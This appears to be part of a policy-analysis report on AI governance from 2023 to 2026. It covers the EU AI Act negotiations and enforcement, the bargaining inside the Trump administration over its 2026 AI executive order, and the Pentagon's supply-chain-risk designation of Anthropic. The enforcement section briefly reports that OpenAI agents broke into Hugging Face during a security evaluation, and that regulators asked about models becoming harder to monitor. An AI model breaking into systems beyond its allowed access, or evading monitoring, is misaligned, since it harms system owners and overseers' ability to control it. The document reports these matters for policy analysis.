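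France, Germany and Italy preferred weak rules to none. Before the Act, EU law placed almost no AI-specific duties on developers of foundation models. The three governments were willing to require model cards and perhaps to add penalties later. In the invented example, they resemble party A at 25, which accepts only a small change, rather than party A at 10, which accepts none.

The Act also banned some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and set requirements for AI in hospitals, hiring and machinery. All three governments said they wanted a comprehensive law. But Parliament also had a veto, and its negotiators, who were united enough to leave the room together, would not accept an Act without binding duties for foundation models. France's alternative to the December deal was therefore no AI Act, and probably a collection of different national laws, rather than an Act that left foundation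 models alone. This made the deal more attractive to France.

The voting rule then made it risky for France to oppose the text at the last minute. If every government had held a veto, France could have blocked the text alone in January 2024. Under a qualified majority, it needed Germany, Italy and at least one more country to oppose it too, and each had its own reasons to settle. Once Germany and Italy accepted the text, France would have lost publicly by voting no, without changing the outcome. The unanimous vote in February is therefore poor evidence that France was satisfied.

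The approaching elections pushed in the same direction, because without a deal beforehand, negotiators would have had to continue with a new Parliament and perhaps start again on the most difficult points. How much this mattered is uncertain, since a deadline puts pressure on both sides. Parliament might have conceded more if it had feared delay more than the other side did.

The split probably did not decide whether the rules became law, but it may well have decided some of their content, and it came close to having a larger effect. The same disagreement could have stopped the Act if the Council had still acted by unanimity, or if Germany had abstained and France, Italy and Austria had voted no. The effect of a division among elites depends heavily on how many of them can block a law on their own.

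### The code of practice

The Act left the details of compliance to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from nearly a thousand participants, including companies, academics and campaigners. The Commission published the final version on July 10, 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is meant only for developers of models with systemic risk.

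OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, and so did Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright rules.

Mistral signed the code even though its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had joined other European business leaders in early July in asking the EU to pause much of the Act for two years. Signing was a small burden compared with the Act itself. Once the duties were certain to apply, Mistral could learn from the code how the Commission would interpret them, and signing made the company look cooperative. The American companies similarly accepted SB 53 after it had become the likely outcome.

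Meta's refusal to sign the code split the industry again but could not block anything. The Act still applies to companies that don't sign, and they must show their compliance another way. The code's legal weakness is that only official European standards give companies a presumption that they comply with the law, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models.

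### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply on August 2, 2026. The case for a delay was partly practical, because European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would need. Business leaders and several governments also wanted lighter rules.

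Two rounds of talks between Parliament and the governments on simplifying the AI Act failed, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. Negotiators reached a deal on May 7, 2026, after nine hours in the third round, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. The treatment of industrial AI was a late obstacle. Visser's *AI Omnibus* notes that AI covered by the EU's machinery rules will no longer automatically count as high-risk. Parliament approved the package on June 16, and the Council gave final approval at the end of the month.

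Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applications, now have until December 2, 2027 to comply. Those built into regulated products have until August 2, 2028. The package also bans AI apps that create nude images of people without their consent. Raposo (2026) thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic and writes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

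The duties for foundation models, which had nearly broken up the talks in 2023, kept their original timetable. Veto rights protect existing law, so in 2023 they favored opponents of the new rules. By 2026 the rules were existing law, and anyone who wanted to remove them had to convince both Parliament and a qualified majority of governments. The delay for high-risk systems was easier to agree on because the alternative was enforcing rules without the standards that explained how to follow them.

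### Enforcement in late 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office handles most of the enforcement. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, a small number given that it may have to examine dozens of models from companies with far more experts.

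The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative before August and saw the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to be ready.

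The EU already had a serious incident to look into. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterward. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

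By early December the Commission was known to have used its new powers only to ask such questions, and it had announced no fine or ban. In an open letter, several nonprofits, two members of Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to respond to inadequate answers with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, including how much computing they used. To check those declarations, the EU will need more people who can test a frontier model themselves.

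## How conflict inside the executive shaped US orders from 2023 to 2026

An American executive order needs only the president's signature, whereas an EU law on AI needs the consent of Parliament and of most national governments. US officials who disagree about an order can't block it themselves, so their disagreement matters only if it changes what the president does. On May 21, 2026, President Trump talked to people who opposed an AI order and then called off the signing ceremony a few hours before it was due to start, but he signed almost the same text twelve days later.

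### Allison's three models

The best-known theory of conflict inside governments comes from Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971). The book explains the Cuban Missile Crisis, the October 1962 standoff over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, three times, using a different model each time.

The first model treats a government as a single rational person who compares the options and picks the best one. On this view, the United States chose a naval blockade because it put pressure on the Soviet Union with less risk of war than an air strike.

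The second model treats a government as a set of large organizations that mostly follow routines. Soviet crews in Cuba laid out their missile sites just as they did at home and at first hardly camouflaged them, so American analysts recognized the sites in spy-plane photographs. Crews following their usual procedures would do this, but nobody planning a secret deployment would have chosen it.

In the third model, officials with different posts, interests and access to the president bargain with each other. The military chiefs wanted an air strike, while Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued for something less drastic. Such bargaining can produce a policy that nobody wanted at the start.

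Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff, developed the third model in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974). He argued that officials defend their organization's budget, its independence, and what they see as its central mission. Each kind of decision has a usual route to the president, and officials who expect to lose on that route may leak documents or go around it. The conflict continues after the president decides, because the people who carry out an order can delay it or interpret it narrowly.

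The theory's most testable prediction is that "where you stand depends on where you sit", a saying that goes back to Rufus Miles, an official in the federal budget bureau in the late 1940s. One of the bureau's examiners, who had harshly criticized an agency, took a better-paid job there and was soon defending it against the bureau.

### Two objections to the bargaining model

In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), Stephen Krasner objected that the president chooses most of the officials involved in a decision. Kennedy decided who took part in the discussions about Cuba, and any president can dismiss a cabinet secretary or ignore one. Officials therefore get their way mostly when the president already agrees with them or isn't paying attention. Krasner also worried that blaming the bureaucracy lets presidents escape responsibility for their own decisions.

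*Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), by Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond, instead criticizes Allison for specifying the models too loosely. The bargaining model includes so many factors, from personality to deadlines, that some combination will fit almost any outcome. It also neglects hierarchy, even though a president outranks the other bargainers.

As with political opportunity theory, the remedy is to state the predictions first. If bargaining among officials decides what happens to AI orders, the views they argue for should depend on the posts they hold, and outcomes should change when their access to the president changes. If Krasner is right, outcomes should follow the president's own views, whoever advises him.

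### Biden's Executive Order 14110

The White House itself ran the drafting of President Biden's AI order. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, led the work with Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser. Politico reported in December 2023 that researchers at RAND, a think tank whose president had recently worked in Biden's White House, had helped with the reporting provisions. Biden seems to have been interested too. Reed told the Associated Press that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given Biden more to worry about.

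The order gave more than 100 tasks to more than 50 federal bodies, by the Congressional Research Service's count, rather than creating a regulator. Many of these tasks were close to work the agencies already did. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency, had to write guidelines for red-teaming. The Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, had to develop tests of whether models could help people build nuclear or biological weapons. The Department of Homeland Security was given work on critical infrastructure. The Treasury only had to write a report on how banks should manage cybersecurity risks from AI. Allison's second model explains this pattern well. Spreading the work so widely also left few agencies with a reason to object.

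Companies had to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report as well. The order relied on a part of the Defense Production Act that let officials collect information from companies but not stop a release. Commerce had used it for years to survey defense suppliers, so this too extended an existing routine. Republican critics said that Congress had never meant the act for civilian software. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

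Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on January 20, 2025, along with dozens of other Biden orders. The Republican platform had promised this the previous July, and no prominent group of Republicans fought to keep the order. This was a disagreement between the parties rather than a division within one. The 2024 election decided the order's fate, since Kamala Harris, Biden's vice president, would almost certainly have kept it. The revocation counts against the claim that elite divisions decide what happens to AI safety measures. The case is important because no other federal measure had put a binding duty on frontier developers.

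The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up inside NIST, survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and continued testing models under voluntary agreements with companies. By 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all had such agreements, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

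### The signing that Trump called off

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The model itself may have helped force the government to act, but officials disagreed about how to respond. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with bank executives. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, played down Hassett's remarks inside the administration, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*, and aides rewrote the draft order to exclude mandatory licensing.

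Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that by mid-May these disagreements and preparations for Trump's summit in China were holding up the order. CAISI's announcements of new testing agreements had disappeared from NIST's website. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a three-way "knife fight" between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials who sided with the industry.

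Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wanted the order. Its main opponent was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as Trump's AI czar but still advised the president. Even after the rewrite, Sacks worried that voluntary reviews would one day become mandatory.

On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony for an AI executive order the next afternoon. That night and the following morning, Trump spoke with Sacks, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes an official who said that Sacks had called without anyone else knowing and "derailed it". The White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was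 due to start, when some executives were already on planes to Washington.

Trump said that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* relays a less flattering explanation, that the most important chief executives couldn't attend the photo opportunity and would have sent deputies. Both explanations could be true, since the absences might have been enough to sway a president who already disliked parts of the order.

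The industry and Trump's supporters were also split. OpenAI had reportedly supported the order (SiliconANGLE, *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback*, 2026). Days before the planned signing, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had asked him for mandatory testing of advanced models, which was much more than the draft contained.

### How Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the order

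In the days after the cancellation, aides told WIRED that reconciling the factions would achieve nothing unless Trump agreed. *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* quotes one official describing the process as "back to the drawing board". Sacks posted that unnecessary regulation was the biggest threat to American innovation. Wiles took charge of the group that wanted to revive the order, and Bessent met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other executives.

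WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes the final days before Trump signed the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that their models would only become more powerful, so it couldn't put off an order forever. Officials worked through the weekend. On Monday, June 1, Wiles and Bessent attended a meeting at the White House, and Sacks joined by phone. Trump concluded that enough of the industry would accept a 30-day review period, and he approved the order that night. Aides finished the text on Tuesday morning, and Trump signed it without a ceremony.

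### What changed between the draft and the signed order

Politico published the draft on May 22, so anyone can compare it with the final text. Gizmodo reprints the draft in full, and AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the order Trump signed.

| Subject | Draft, May 2026 | Signed order, June 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's early access to a model | Up to 90 days before other trusted partners get it | Up to 30 days before |
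| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | The same |
| Who decides that a model is covered | The director of the NSA | The same |
| Mandatory licensing | The section on frontier models doesn't authorize it | The same, word for word |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury forms it and consults other agencies | The same |
| Tests and voluntary framework | Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop them and consult NIST's director | The same, but they consult NIST through the commerce secretary |

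The only large change from the draft was to the review period, which was cut from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. The length matters because companies release models so often. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed to a recent period in which six models came out within three months, so with a 90-day window officials might have had to review about six at once.

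Sacks's allies have claimed more than this. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports a source's claim that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the clause about licensing and that Sacks had secured a voluntary framework limited to advanced models. Sacks may well have won these terms in the earlier rewrite, but the call on May 21 didn't produce them, because they were already in the May draft.

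The licensing clause is also weaker than it sounds, because it provides only that nothing in that section of the order authorizes mandatory licensing and leaves the government's powers under other laws untouched. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic's new Fable 5 model went offline because the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to it (Schneider 2026, *Emergency Pod*).

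The Treasury's role is the best sign of bureaucratic bargaining. Finding and fixing software flaws is normally a job for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that defends civilian networks, with technical help from NIST. An industry source complained to Axios that nobody could explain what expertise the Treasury had. CSIS thinks the choice reflects concern for the financial sector and Bessent's own activity since April. The Treasury's role survived the May fight unchanged, probably because Sacks objected to reviewing models at all and had no agency to put in charge. Inserting the commerce secretary above NIST's director was a smaller victory of the same kind, since it made it harder for the White House to bypass the secretary.

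### Who won?

CSIS considers the order a victory for the accelerationists, who want fast AI development with little regulation. Its analysts point out that the order requires nothing of developers, that most big developers already let CAISI test their models, and that tech executives still got the order delayed and softened. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders similarly thought the order did almost nothing to protect Americans.

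Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". The law firm Arnold & Porter agrees in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) that the core of the draft, including classified government review, survived. The order's section on frontier models resembles a proposal by Kevin Frazier and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, for a period in which the government could "kick the tires" of a new model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, disliked the order for giving officials more control over AI and called it a win for the "military-industrial complex".

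The disagreement is mostly about what to compare the order with. The order is a clear defeat for anyone who hoped for the licensing that Hassett had suggested or the mandatory testing that Bannon wanted. But Trump had revoked the only federal reporting duty in January 2025, and Sacks argued in May 2026 that companies were cooperating well enough without an order. Compared with that, giving the NSA a formal role in assessing new models was a substantial change. The safety side got an order, but the accelerationists had already succeeded in keeping it from binding companies before anyone called Trump on May 21.

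Biden's order required companies to report on their models, while Trump's asks them to give the government access to the models themselves. Access can reveal more than a report, but only if the company agrees to it. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) therefore overstates the similarity when it says the new scheme closely mirrors Biden's.

### Do officials' posts predict their positions?

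The table can be used to check the saying that where officials stand depends on where they sit. For each person in this fight, it gives their post, the position that post would suggest, and the position journalists reported.

| Person | Post | What the post suggests | Reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Protect banks from cyberattacks | For early government access |
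| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | Strengthen cyber defense | For early government access |
| Susie Wiles | Chief of staff | Protect the president from political risk | For early government access |
| Pete Hegseth | Defense secretary | Keep powerful models from China | For greater barriers around models like Mythos |
| Howard Lutnick | Commerce secretary | Keep testing at CAISI | Little part in the order |
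| Kevin Hassett | Director, National Economic Council | Avoid burdens on business | Suggested licensing |
| Ryan Baasch | Hassett's deputy | Avoid burdens on business | Against licensing |
| David Sacks | Outside adviser | Nothing definite | Against the order |

Bessent and Cairncross fit the saying well. Lutnick does too. WIRED's sources said he stayed out of the process partly because CAISI already gave him early access to new models. If so, he had little reason to fight for an order that gave other departments the same access.

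The prediction that officials' positions follow from their posts fits Hassett and Baasch much worse, because they worked in the same office and took opposite sides on licensing. Hassett's position is especially hard to explain by his job, since the head of an economic council would normally be among the first to warn about the cost of licensing. Sacks is also hard to explain this way, because he opposed regulation as AI czar and continued to oppose it after leaving. One could reply that his main allegiance was always to venture capital, but then the prediction is based on his financial interests rather than his government post.

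The table also illustrates Bendor and Hammond's complaint. A defense secretary might want to restrict Mythos to keep it away from China, or might want companies free to build such models quickly so that the military can use them. Either view would seem obvious in hindsight. Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism* puts Hegseth at the head of a camp that wanted stronger restrictions, while WIRED reported that the Pentagon played a secondary role and that its undersecretary Emil Michael mainly wanted early access to models. Accounts of the camps also differ. The Next Web and Raw Story both counted three but defined them differently, and a senior White House official told WIRED that it was "an argument with ten sides".

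An official's post predicted fairly well whether they would want a role in testing AI models, but less well whether they would want to regulate the companies. Wiles, who coordinated the administration's AI policy for eight months, has since left her post as White House chief of staff, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, so a better test may come soon. If the next chief of staff also pushes for safeguards, the job was probably part of the reason.

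### Did the president's own views matter more?

A source told Axios that the main reason for the cancellation was that Trump "just hates regulation". According to another Axios report, Trump was not keen on the order even before Sacks got involved. This is a simple example of Krasner's argument. Sacks had no authority over anyone in the government and could stop the ceremony only because the president took his call and liked what he heard.

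Trump's dislike of regulation explains why Wiles and Bessent asked only for a voluntary scheme, and why Hassett's licensing idea disappeared within weeks. Advisers don't usually propose what they know the president will reject, so his views can shape a draft he has never read.

Trump's hatred of regulation can't explain why he refused to sign on May 21 but signed on June 2, since he presumably hated it just as much on both days. His decision probably changed because of the shorter review period, the companies' assurances or the aides' persistence, all of which came out of bargaining among people with access to him.

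Krasner could answer that the bargaining was only a search for an order Trump could accept. This seems right, and it makes the two explanations less opposed than they look. The president's views limited what was possible, and officials and executives bargained within those limits. It also means that the officials who wanted the order had less power than their titles suggest, since a few phone calls were enough to stop a scheduled signing that the treasury secretary, the chief of staff and the national cyber director all supported.

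### The twelve days as a near-experiment

The period from May 21 to June 2 is the closest thing to an experiment in the history of these measures. The president and the main officials were the same, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the two texts nearly identical. Public opinion can't have moved much in less than two weeks. The main difference on May 21 was that opponents spoke to Trump at the last minute and the order's supporters had no chance to answer. On June 1 both sides took part in the same meeting.

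The comparison suggests that the calls were decisive in delaying the order. They came before the cancellation, and the White House is unlikely to have invited executives to Washington for a signing it expected to cancel. The quoted official's remark that Sacks derailed the order is direct evidence, but the official was anonymous and may have wanted someone to blame. The calls were probably also decisive in cutting the period from 90 days to 30, since the draft still had 90 days on the day scheduled for the signing.

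They were clearly not enough to stop the order permanently. It is less clear whether the order would have returned without Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross, because Trump had spoken of postponing it and may always have meant to sign something.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The review period and the meeting changed at the same time, so nobody can tell whether Trump would have signed the 90-day version if both sides had attended the meeting. The leak of the draft may also have affected the outcome, because the warnings about licensing looked exaggerated once people could read how mild the draft was. Almost everything known about the meetings comes from unnamed sources, most of whom belonged to one faction or another. Trump is also known for reversing himself, so this one reversal is weak evidence of how other presidents behave.

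The thirty-day coding rule also causes a problem here, because it sets the cutoff for an order signed on June 2 at May 3. *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026) was discussing reported plans to vet frontier models by May 8, but the published accounts of infighting date from later that month. Unless earlier memos come out, the order counts as having no recorded division, which plainly misdescribes what happened. The rule works for bills, which take months, but its cutoff is too early for executive orders. Moving the cutoff now that the outcome is known would defeat its purpose, so the order is better used as evidence of how a split can work than as another case in the tally.

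Even with a later cutoff, the prediction would be mixed, because the split among Trump's advisers should have hurt the order and the split between OpenAI and companies such as Meta should have helped it.

### The testing framework that the White House kept private

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 the White House said the agencies had met the deadline but declined to describe the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the testing process but not the framework, though an official said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

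The next day officials briefed a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia, and those present agreed to the arrangement. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports some of the contents. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit a model when it is almost ready for release. During the review it stays in a high-security environment with all access logged, and even the company's own staff apparently have only limited use of it.

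The review seems to leave out models whose weights anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials. Developers of these open models are spared the process, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models with a kind of government approval.

People who agree on little else criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, said that a rulebook known only to tech companies "doesn't work". Thierer said the framework was effectively a licensing regime. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, objected to burying AI oversight "inside the national security apparatus".

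Halperin argued that officials keep fighting over a policy after the president decides. The signed order gave them room to do so, because it left the hardest questions, such as which models it covers and who the trusted partners are, to officials who had disagreed about the order itself. Nobody has published their answers, so outsiders can't tell which officials prevailed.

### The regulator that stalled

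In July the administration considered a much bigger step. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded body that regulates American brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI regulator would have reported to the same commission. Wiles was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it.

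This time the companies were mostly in favor. They had complained about improvised government decisions, such as the export controls that took Fable 5 offline and the changes officials had asked OpenAI to make before releasing its Sol model. That same month, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a similar proposal for independent experts to test models for cyber and biological risks. Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and even Musk praised it. On July 23 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration could soon agree on such a body.

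By late August, a draft executive order to create a new AI regulator had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) describes the planned body as a public-private organization that would supervise the release of AI models. At a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina in early September, Sacks said publicly that he opposed a new regulator because plenty of laws already applied to AI. Before the meeting, a White House official had told Reuters that the United States would urge other countries not to create their own regulators, a position that would have been awkward to argue while setting one up at home.

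Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy were also competing for jurisdiction and influence over AI policy. Michael Kratsios, who runs the office, hosted the first day of the meeting, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick hosted the second. A person familiar with the administration described the office as a shop of "thinkers" without Commerce's legal powers. The White House called the story fake news.

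Bessent and Wiles worked on both the June order and the proposed regulator, and Sacks opposed both. Leading companies were more united behind the idea of a regulator than they had been behind the order, yet the proposal stalled. So agreement among the companies was not enough while the administration was divided, as the claim about elite divisions predicts. But nobody has publicly explained why the draft stalled, and a permanent regulator was far more ambitious than the order's 30 days of voluntary access. A president who hates regulation might have rejected it even if Sacks had supported it.

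In mid-September the administration was still divided over whether to rein in AI, and Trump was calling warnings that AI could wipe out humanity a "hoax", according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). Senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). Two weeks later Trump signed the White House accord, which created no new regulator.

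## Divisions within the security establishment

The executive order of June 2026 assigned the NSA to decide which AI models have dangerous hacking abilities. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, whose secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security three months earlier. Despite this designation, the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model by the time Trump signed the order. American security agencies clearly don't act in unison on AI, but it is harder to show that their differences have determined whether any safety rule passed or failed.

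### What the agencies want

Military commanders want a model that will do any lawful task, including in combat. Procurement officials want a supplier who can't change the product or withdraw it at a bad moment. Cyber defenders want the strongest model early, so that they can find and fix flaws before an enemy does. Intelligence agencies want the same model partly to find flaws they can leave unfixed and use to break into foreign networks. The NSA does both cyber defense and intelligence. Export control officials at the Commerce Department want to keep advanced chips and models away from China.

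An official who wants several of these things may have to choose among them. For example, Anthropic had one of the strongest models for finding software flaws but would not accept the military's standard terms.

### The contract terms

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's general model, in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. The fullest public account of how the relationship broke down is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

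The terms let the military use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, the use of weapons that kill without a human making the decision). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

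In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic's Dario Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. As Judge Lin later pointed out, these threats contradict each other, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

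Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

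### Both sides' reasons

The Pentagon's case rests on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, that it wanted a role in approving operations, and that it had become hostile in the press. In a later court statement, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the military at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) makes a milder argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but thinks a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty by reserving control over lawful uses.

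Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. It also thought that "lawful" was too weak a limit on surveillance, because Congress had written the law before AI changed what surveillance could do. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The Pentagon had a good reason not to buy Claude, since a commander can't plan around a supplier who might have to approve something by telephone. But Hegseth's announcement also stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude in its payroll office, which this reason doesn't justify. The sabotage argument also weakened. By the summer, government lawyers had stopped relying on Anthropic's supposed access to working models and warned instead that it might deliver a poisoned update. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think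 we are very close here." The designation looks more like pressure in a negotiation than the result of a security assessment, although two of the three appeals judges who reviewed it disagreed.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two separate statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company sued in two courts on March 9.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
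| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on sabotage by an adversary | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 procurement security act |
| First ruling | Blocked the designation on March 26 | Refused to pause the designation on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Illegal, August 27 | Lawful by 2–1, September 25 |
| Practical effect | Relief from the wider bans announced by Trump and Hegseth | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

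In the California case, Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond and misused a law aimed at saboteurs. She emphasized that the Pentagon could still choose any supplier it liked.

The appeals court in Washington deferred more to the Pentagon. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that when the court refused to pause Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, it weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. Huamani's (2026) *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

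Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

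The Pentagon meanwhile went ahead with removing Claude. It had planned to finish by the end of August but took until about October because Claude was built into many systems, according to a Korean report that relays the BBC (정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the defense contractor Palantir, said the switch had no operational impact (Stan (2026), *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He had reason to be reassuring, because Palantir runs the Maven Smart System, a military data platform that had used Claude.

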